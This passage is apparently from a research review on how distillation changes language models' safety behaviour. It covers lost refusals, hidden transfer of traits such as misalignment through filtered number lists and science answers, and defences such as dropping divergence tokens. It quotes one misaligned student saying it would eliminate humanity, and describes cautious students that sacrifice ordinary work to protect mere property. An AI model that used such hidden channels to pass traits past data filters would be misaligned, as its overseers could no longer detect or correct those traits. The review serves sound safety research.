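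The distillation result is even harder to extend to refusals. Lee and colleagues' students started with random weights and could learn only from the distillation data. In practice, a student has often learned about dangerous subjects during its own pretraining, and distilling from a teacher that doesn't discuss them doesn't remove that knowledge. Whether the student also learns to refuse depends on its training text.

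## Refusals after distillation on harmless data

Distillation can make a student comply with harmful requests it previously refused, fail to pass on the teacher's refusals, or both. Researchers can detect the first problem by comparing the student before and after training, and the second by comparing the student with the teacher.

### Three students that already refused

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studied the first loss. The student models were chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that already refused most harmful requests. Each had a larger teacher from its own family: Llama-3.1-8B for Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B for Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B for Qwen2.5-3B.

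The training data were about 11,400 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions with answers. One asks which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss had two equal parts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first part, cross-entropy, falls as the student gives Dolly's own answers a higher probability. The second is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. The training prompts include no harmful requests, so neither part directly rewards the student for continuing to refuse them.

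The researchers trained two versions of each student. One used the model's chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the model's answer, and the other used the same text under plain headings. They tested every student in chat format, which is how people normally use these models, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the students on Dolly without a teacher.

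| Attack success (%) | Before training | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
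| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation in chat format raised attack success in every row, by up to 27.6 points for Llama on HarmBench and 35.3 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. The plain format did less damage in every row.

The last column suggests that the teacher often didn't cause the loss of refusals. Gemma on SORRY-Bench and Qwen on both benchmarks lost slightly more refusals when fine-tuned on the same answers without a teacher. Using a teacher clearly increased the loss only on HarmBench, for Llama and to a lesser extent for Gemma. However, some of the fine-tuning figures may be unreliable. The paper gives two different SORRY-Bench results for Gemma after fine-tuning in plain format, 28.7% and 17.8%, and its fine-tuning results on two other benchmarks seem to mix fractions with percentages.

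Llama improved less when trained in plain format. Its score for matching reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8, compared with 29.0 when trained in chat format. Some of the damage to refusals appeared only when the researchers tested the models in plain format. In that test, the Gemma student trained in plain format fulfilled 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before training, and its HarmBench rate rose from 17.8% to 34.8%. Plain training therefore offers better protection when people use the normal chat interface than when someone has the weights and can choose any format.

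### Is the student's format the main cause?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main driver of the loss. They tested this by giving teacher and student different formats, with these changes in attack success:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +0.6 | +17.6 | +3.1 | +2.7 |
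| Plain | Chat | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Chat | Plain | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Chat | Chat | +4.1 | +27.6 | +35.3 | +8.0 |

Students trained in chat format lost many refusals only when the teacher also used chat format, which suggests that the student's format is not the main cause. With a plain-format teacher, no rate rose by more than 2.3 points. Switching the teacher to chat format added 33 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and 26 for Llama on HarmBench.

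Attack success rose by an average of 1.6 points when only the student used chat format and by 0.2 points when only the teacher did. The evidence for the paper's claim is this difference, which is far smaller than the losses it is meant to explain. The large losses all came from pairs with matching formats, including one pair that used no chat format. In the same discussion, Budathoki and colleagues call matched chat formatting the primary source of the damage, which fits their table much better.

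It is unclear why a mismatch protected the students so well. Fine-tuning on Dolly in chat format, with no teacher, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench by 37.1 points. The student with a plain-format teacher had the same cross-entropy term as half of its loss, yet its rate rose by only 2.3 points. The mismatched teacher may have kept the student close to its old behaviour, or the two halves of the loss may have conflicted so that the student learned little of anything. Task scores for the mismatched students would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none.

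The teachers' training may also matter. The paper describes them as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B in chat format raised the attack success rate against it on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%, compared with 12.6% after fine-tuning in plain format. If the researchers fine-tuned the distillation teachers this way, the chat-format teacher had already lost many of its refusals, and both halves of the loss may have pushed the student toward refusing less.

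Chat format is a disadvantage with reverse KL as well as forward KL. Chat-format training with reverse KL raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 41.3% and Llama's on HarmBench to 26.6%. But the surprising loss of refusals in the plain-format Llama student almost disappeared, with a HarmBench rate of 12.6% instead of the 29.8% seen with forward KL. That loss may therefore be specific to one training setup.

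### What happened to the refusal direction

Kadadekar found that quantization barely changed the refusal direction, even in models that had lost most of their refusals. Budathoki and colleagues found that it often changed substantially in distilled students. They measured its cosine similarity to the original direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after training in chat format, but at least 0.97 for all three after training in plain format.

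Preserving the direction still did not guarantee that the student would keep refusing harmful requests. The plain-format Llama student had a similarity of 0.97, and its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, but HarmBench attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often.

The measurement may also exaggerate the effect of chat format. The researchers computed each direction using Dolly prompts in chat format as the harmless examples. The chat-format students had trained on the same kind of text, so their activations on the harmless prompts could have shifted even if they still processed harmful requests the same way.

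Changing the activations directly gives some evidence that the direction matters. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students reduced attack success on 40 harmful prompts from 12.5% to zero for Qwen and from 15% to 5% for Llama. Removing the direction from the chat-format students raised attack success from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma. Removal lowered attack success for Llama, but only because many answers became repetitive or irrelevant.

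### Training on the teacher's refusals

One possible remedy is to include harmful requests in the training data, so that the student sees how its teacher handles them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They wanted to improve refusals in languages other than English, where safety training is often weaker.

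The researchers used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and gave it about 28,000 unsafe or sensitive prompts in ten languages. OpenAI does not reveal the model's token probabilities, so the researchers trained the students only on its written answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from another collection, in four of the training languages and six new ones.

| Successful jailbreaks (%) | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
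|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

The teacher's rate was 3.1%, so Gemma and Qwen had little room to improve. All three students got worse, and Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points. The students showed both kinds of loss, since they failed to match the teacher and also lost refusals they already had.

Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, whose rate ranged from 11.7% to 13.9% over four runs. In three of those runs, Llama instead gave more answers that were incoherent or irrelevant. The rate also rose by 6.8 points for a larger student, Gemma-3-12B.

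Some of the increase may come from better language skills. Before training, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant. That share fell by about 10% after training, and unsafe answers rose by a corresponding amount. A model that can't answer questions in Swahili will have a low jailbreak rate whether or not it would refuse harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call boundary refusals, answers that are technically safe but discuss a dangerous or offensive subject in detail. Asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, the teacher wrote a short essay that mentioned the motorways and then explained why the regime's crimes outweighed any benefit. After training, Gemma also wrote an essay, but it listed nationalism, anti-communism and antisemitism among the ideas that had appealed to Germans. The student seems to have learned to discuss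 the subject at length without learning the teacher's judgement about what to say.

A judge model classified 57.2% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary refusals and 9.7% as neither. Training on the simple refusals alone reversed the damage for Llama and Qwen and reduced it for Gemma.

This doesn't establish that the boundary refusals caused the damage. The experiment also removed the answers classified as "neither", a category that includes harmful compliance, and those may have caused a disproportionate share of the damage. The remaining set was also much smaller. Removing only the "neither" answers, or a random 43% of all the answers, could help separate these causes.

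The improvement may also bring unnecessary refusals, because a student trained only on short refusals might refuse anything that looks sensitive. The four-bit Llama model similarly refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues did not test for unnecessary refusals, but they did test mathematical ability, which fell in all three students with either training set.

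### Traces of the student's original model

A safer teacher does not necessarily produce a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) gave several reasoning models a written safety policy and had them work through harmful requests. They filtered out unsafe results and trained six smaller models on the rest, without showing these students the policy. Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training prompts, but some produced less safe students than smaller teachers did.

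The students were also inconsistent. A student that gave an unsafe answer would often give a safe one on another attempt, and for many of these prompts more than half of eight attempts were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's activations with those of the same model before distillation and found that they were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They therefore generated eight answers and picked the one on which the two models' activations differed most, which lowered attack success by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

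They take this as evidence that the unsafe answers come from the student's original model, whose tendencies the new training suppressed but did not remove. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The training examples were all safe, so any answer resembling them would tend to differ more from the original model. The comparison therefore shows which answers the training influenced less, but it doesn't establish why those answers were unsafe.

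### Does distillation lose implicit constraints?

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) suggest more broadly that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task while losing the implicit constraints that keep the teacher's answers safe. If so, the dispositions that nobody wrote down would be most at risk.

The experiment concerned explanations rather than refusals. The student, Llama-3-8B, had to judge whether a question called for treating demographic groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. The teacher, a DeepSeek model, wrote a short explanation of the correct judgement for each of 4,800 training questions.

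The student's accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In the paper's example, the trained student correctly says that the diocese may prefer Catholics, then adds that Catholics have superior moral understanding. On 435 of 1,624 test questions (26.8%), a judge model rated the student's explanation as more harmful than the one it gave before training. The teacher's explanations showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of questions.

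The gap between 2.0% and 26.8% is good evidence that the student did not simply copy harmful text from its teacher. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, for several reasons:

- The teacher received the correct judgement in advance, along with instructions not to repeat or elaborate on harmful content. Its restraint was therefore partly a response to explicit instructions, which makes it a poor example of an implicit constraint.
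- In 275 of the 435 cases, the student's explanation had already raised some concern before training. Entirely new problems appeared in the other 160, about 10% of all questions.
- Most of the cases were ones in which the student failed to point out a harmful assumption that it had noticed before. A small model might do this because it misunderstood the question.
- An automatic toxicity score rose by 7%, but from 0.000038 to 0.000041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm, if real, was too subtle for that score to measure well.

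Pan and colleagues also gave the teacher stronger safety instructions. The number of worsened explanations fell from 435 to 182, but accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment also fell, from 71.6% to 59.6%. So what the student kept depended on how the teacher wrote the examples, which a general rule about explicit and implicit knowledge would not predict. Such a rule also does not easily explain experiments in which students picked up a teacher's dispositions from unrelated data. Pan and colleagues say the hypothesis needs further investigation.

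### Different behaviours, different directions

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four students that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 with ordinary chat models of the same family and size. They found a more complicated pattern than a general weakening of safety training, which should make most safety-related behaviours worse together.

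On a set of harmful prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones. The distilled models also declined fewer questions about events after their training data ended, 8.2% compared with 24.5% for the chat models. But when asked whether an everyday action was morally wrong, they declined 32.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. Some of these responses may have been counted as refusals only because they didn't give the verdict in the required words.

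The distilled models leaked fewer personal details than the chat models. The researchers put people's personal details into a conversation and asked the models to repeat them. After three examples of declining such requests, the distilled models leaked 5.1% of the details and the chat models leaked 22.4%. After three examples of giving the details away, the distilled models leaked 49.7% and the chat models leaked 96.5%.

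The averages for toxicity and stereotyping hide large differences between models:

| Distilled model | Toxicity score (%), chat model → distilled | Stereotyped answers (%), chat model → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9 → 23.3 | 16 → 39 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6 → 15.7 | 2 → 2 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 → 19.7 | 0 → 1 |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4 → 22.4 | 0 → 0 |

Kini and colleagues report that average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 20.3% after distillation. Their baseline figure matches the average of the four chat models in the table plus a fifth that has no distilled counterpart. Without the fifth model, the average hardly changes, from 20.0% to 20.3%, because two students got worse and two got better. They also report that stereotyping more than doubled, but almost all of that increase comes from the smallest model.

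These comparisons are probably better evidence that the students failed to acquire refusals than that they lost them. DeepSeek's documentation lists the students' starting points as base models, which have not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse. If that is right, the students never had the refusals of the chat models they are compared with. Anything they learned about refusing came from R1's answers, which DeepSeek chose mainly to teach reasoning.

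### Anthropic's claim about illicit distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also wrote, "Illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards," but two sentences later it said only that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards".

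In the statement, Anthropic describes internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and details that matched particular researchers, all of which are evidence of who used Claude and how. The claim about safeguards is a prediction, because Anthropic reports no refusal rate for any model trained on Claude's answers and does not compare such a model with a similar one trained without them.

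Anthropic also has an interest in the prediction, because a claim that copied models are dangerous helps its business and its policy position. The three companies compete with it, and it argues in the same statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported. The claim may still be true, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want independent tests.

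The data the companies are said to have collected makes the prediction plausible. According to Anthropic, all three campaigns targeted skills such as coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. Claude has little reason to refuse ordinary requests for these, so its answers would give a student few refusals to learn from. Training on them might weaken an existing habit of refusing harmful requests, as training on Dolly did, while a student that started as a base model would have no such habit to begin with. Distillation also wouldn't copy Anthropic's safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account bans.

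Anthropic points out that AI companies routinely distil their own models, and a company that did so using only coding tasks would run the same risk as one that distilled a model illicitly. It could avoid the problem more easily, because it could add its own safety data and put its existing filters around the student. The three accused companies could also train their models to refuse after distillation, but Anthropic's statement doesn't discuss whether they did.

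Outsiders can check part of the claim by measuring how often the companies' released models refuse harmful requests. To find out whether distillation caused any weakness, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and test both versions before any further safety training. Only the companies have the data to do that.

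## A teacher's dispositions passed on through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a disposition from training data even when readers can find no trace of it there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. Their paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Owls and number sequences

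The basic experiment works like this:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They discard every response that doesn't fit a strict numerical format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the owl instruction. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

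The student chose owls more than 60% of the time when the teacher and student were the same version of GPT-4.1, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, chose owls 12% of the time. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

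Cloud and colleagues then used a misaligned teacher, a model that often gave malicious or dangerous answers because it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its output, according to Scientific American. In another version, the teacher solved mathematics problems, and they kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. Students became misaligned in both versions. One said that if it ruled the world, it would end suffering by eliminating humanity. In the mathematics version, control students trained on the reasoning of teachers that weren't misaligned did not become misaligned.

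The evidence suggests that hints missed by the filters do not explain the effect. Neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, could reliably find the trait in the data. Stronger evidence comes from comparing students. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, although a hint with an ordinary meaning should have worked on both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* abstract accordingly limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

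### One small step from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why teacher and student need a shared base. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights they both start from. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss $L$, such as one that rewards naming owls, and let $\Delta_T$ be the resulting change in its weights. This step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on every other kind of input, including lists of numbers. The change is about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$.

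The student now takes one small step to bring its own outputs on those lists closer to the teacher's. If it minimizes the squared difference, its step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step went downhill on the owl loss, so the student's step also goes downhill or, at worst, stays level. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar one-step case.

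For example, take a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is $w_1 + w_2$, and the number it outputs is $w_1$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 0.1, which raises its preference to 0.2 and its output to 0.1. A student that starts from the same zero weights and learns only to match the output raises $w_1$ to 0.1, so its preference for owls rises to 0.1, half the teacher's. A differently built student might output $-w_1$ instead. It would have to lower $w_1$ to $-0.1$ to match the teacher, and its preference for owls would fall.

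The theorem assumes identical starting weights, very small steps, and a student that matches the teacher's outputs directly. The experiments with language models satisfy only the first assumption. Training takes many steps, and the student sees sampled numbers instead of the probabilities behind them. The owl teacher was only given an extra instruction, so its weights had not changed.

Other researchers have tried to fill these gaps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local result, and adds that a larger change in the teacher gives a clearer signal at first but can reduce the share of it that a student recovers over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that, in a small classifier of handwritten digits, the student's steps kept pointing in the teacher's direction during longer training. *Subliminal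 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that when the teacher has only an instruction, the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

### Two teachers and the same science questions

Developers normally distil models on data such as correct answers to science questions, not lists of numbers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a disposition also passes to a student through such answers, and whether it reaches students from other model families. They call a shift in the student "imprinting" if it depends on which teacher wrote the answers.

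The disposition was willingness to risk hurting people, measured with ManagerBench. This benchmark puts a model in charge of an operation and offers it two options. In one scenario, new delivery routes would halve delivery times but bring a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of such scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. In a second set of scenarios, only property is at risk, and a sensible model should usually accept the loss to get the job done. Control pragmatism is the share of these scenarios in which it does. The second measure is needed because a model that rejected every risky plan would score perfectly on harm avoidance.

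Tang and Yen made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, using 22 short scenarios with two possible endings each. In one, a change carries a 2% chance of injury, and the model either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats 2% as low enough to proceed. They trained one copy towards the cautious endings and another towards the risky ones. While training each copy, they pushed its activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn its preference despite the push. Harm avoidance was 50.6% in the unmodified model, 24.9% in the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% in the harm-avoiding one. Scores for knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly.

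The teachers then answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained three copies of each student, one on each teacher's correct answers. They repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

| Harm avoidance (%) | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the two modified teachers' students |
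|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B teachers** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| **Mistral-Small teachers** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

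The two Qwen teachers differed by 31.4 points, so a 27.7-point gap means most of the difference reached the student. The best-known figures are somewhat high, though. Tang and Yen retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with two more random seeds, and the new runs all gave smaller gaps than the first. Over all three runs, the gap averaged 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.6 for Granite, and it was highly significant in every run.

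The gap is the difference between two trained students, not the change in one student during training. None of the three students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher became significantly less harm-avoiding than before training, and Ministral became more harm-avoiding. They lacked most of the increase seen in the unmodified teacher's students. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became overcautious, more often giving up the job to save mere property. Their control pragmatism fell from 93.5% to 85.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.7% to 81.7% in Granite.

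The Mistral teachers had much less influence, although they differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers. Granite's three students were practically identical. A shared developer doesn't explain the pattern, because Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers and showed a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

The choice of teacher made no consistent difference to students' refusal rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The teachers hardly differed in how often they refused, so this result doesn't rule out refusals being passed on in the same way. But a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change in harm avoidance. Qwen2.5-7B became more compliant on HarmBench whichever Qwen teacher it learned from, much as other students lost refusals after training on harmless data.

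### The 2% of tokens where the teachers differ

To find what carried the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens. They gave both teachers the same beginning of an answer and recorded each one's most likely next token. A token in the answer counts as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicts it and the other teacher predicts a different one. About 2% of tokens met this definition.

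None of the forty most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher had anything to do with harm or safety. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. The pattern was reversed for "Hold", which was a divergence token in 39% of its appearances in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but left these positions out of the loss. For comparison, they left out an equal number of random positions.

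| Harm avoidance (%) by teacher | Qwen2.5-7B: accepting | Qwen2.5-7B: avoiding | Gap | Granite: accepting | Granite: avoiding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left out | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Random positions left out | 31.0 | 58.1 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 53.6 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens left out | 31.7 | 51.3 | 19.6 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 9.5 |

Compared with leaving out the random positions, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, without a significant loss of accuracy on science questions. A small share of the text therefore accounts for a large share of the effect, but not all of it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that the same step removes most of the transfer in number sequences.

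This defence has limits. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the students narrowed almost entirely because the cautious one became less cautious, while the harm-accepting teacher's student barely changed. To find the tokens, a developer also needs a second teacher with the opposite disposition, which they can't build for a disposition they don't know about.

### Rewriting the answers and training the students further

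To break up the teachers' choice of words, Tang and Yen also had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained significantly more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's student. The gap varied a lot. For Granite students, it was about 22 points when Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting and 7 when Granite did.

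The paraphrases stayed close to the originals. In the paraphrases written by Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new answer, and about 65% were divergence tokens there too. A freer paraphrase might remove more of these tokens.

A model that paraphrases a teacher's data can probably pass on its own dispositions too. When Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three models, wrote the paraphrases, all three Qwen2.5-7B students ended up less harm-avoiding than the untrained model. Even the harm-avoiding teacher's student fell by 10 points.

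Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students after distillation. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safety answers, harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students they tested, and attacks from HarmBench succeeded at least 60% of the time. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the other, worked better.

| After general preference training | Harm avoidance (%), before → after | HarmBench attack success (%), before → after |
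|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified teacher | 45.6 → 52.1 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 → 39.3 | 20.5 → 4.0 |
| Granite, unmodified teacher | 44.7 → 72.5 | 9.0 → 0.5 |
| Granite, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1 → 65.5 | 7.0 → 0.5 |

The gap between the two teachers' students shrank from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HarmBench alone, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5-7B student would look safer than the other teacher's, but it still risked people's safety more often. Preference pairs written in the style of ManagerBench did not eliminate the gap either.

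The disposition also passed to students trained by on-policy distillation, even though these students never read text written by the teacher. The students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers differed by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, averaged over three runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher; the harm-avoiding teacher's student scored 35.8%, against 35.5% for the unmodified teacher's student. This is unsurprising because the harm-avoiding teacher had moved only 5.7 points from the unmodified model, while the harm-accepting teacher had moved 25.7.

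### How can a disposition cross between families?

The disposition passed between Granite and Qwen3-32B even though they come from different companies and don't share starting weights. This conflicts with a strict reading of Cloud and colleagues' result, but not with their theorem, which shows that shared starting weights are enough to move a student slightly towards its teacher, not that they are necessary. The case that they are necessary therefore rests on experiments, and the results conflict.

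Some researchers think a preference can pass through number sequences only if the teacher and student started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, so only a student with the same random structure can recover the preference from them. Adding random noise to both models' weights multiplied transfer by 2.7 in Gemma and by 1.8 in Llama, which suggests that the signal depends on features of the weights that carry no meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no clear transfer through number sequences between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction. For instance, OLMo students of a dog-loving Qwen teacher chose dogs 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% before training.

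*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer without a shared start. It used small public models whose starting weights and training data the team could vary one at a time. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, by a typical 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Chance alone would produce far fewer such cases, so the effect is real. But it is small enough that a study with a few runs per pair could easily miss it, and the strongest cases in Pythia often required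 training so long that it damaged the student's language.

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be very simple. They replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference, and OLMo students acquired 5–36%. With on-policy distillation, models that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage over models that didn't.

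Ordinary prose probably also transmits dispositions by a route that number lists lack. An explanation of a physics problem includes many small choices about what to stress and how to weigh competing considerations, and any language model can learn such habits. Several findings fit this idea. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Imprinting survived a paraphrase, which should have destroyed a signal made only of one network's quirks, and a good part of it remained after Tang and Yen removed the divergence tokens.

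Still, nobody has identified these habits. If "how" and "hold" reflect some way of thinking about risk, it is unclear why Granite would learn it from Qwen3-32B but not from Mistral-Small.

### How much passes on as the teacher changes

Most of these studies compare a teacher that has a trait with one that doesn't. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, changed the teacher by degrees. They subtracted the refusal direction from its activations at several strengths, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student from the same family on the answers. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model fulfilled, and calculated a transfer ratio:

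$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{altered teacher's rate} - \text{unaltered teacher's rate}}$$

The control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The ratio is 0 if none of the change reached the student and 1 if all of it did.

| Strength of the change | Llama-2-7B teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B teacher (%) | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) | Llama $\tau$ | Qwen $\tau$ |
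|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A Llama teacher that fulfilled 45% of harmful requests had almost no effect on its student, while one that fulfilled 94% had a large effect. König and colleagues call this a threshold and suggest that Llama's safety training resists weak influences. In Qwen, the student's rate rose steadily with the teacher's. The contrast at the lower strengths depends on few prompts, since Qwen's rise from 6% to 12% is six requests. The evidence is stronger at 0.15, where the Qwen student fulfilled 25 requests and the Llama student 5.

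Some of this may not be subliminal. A teacher with its refusal direction suppressed may answer even harmless questions in a more eager tone, which a student could simply copy. König and colleagues also didn't subtract a random direction for comparison, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the teacher in any way. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs had broken down.

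### Dispositions that nobody planted

If harm avoidance can pass from teacher to student through science answers, good judgement about invoices might too, even though no example mentions an invoice. But researchers had put most of these traits into the teacher deliberately, with an instruction, targeted training or a change to its activations. Such a trait is unusually strong and, in Tang and Yen's case, lies exactly along the line that the test measures. An implicit behaviour may be much weaker, and the Llama results suggest that a small difference in the teacher can fail to transfer to the student at all.

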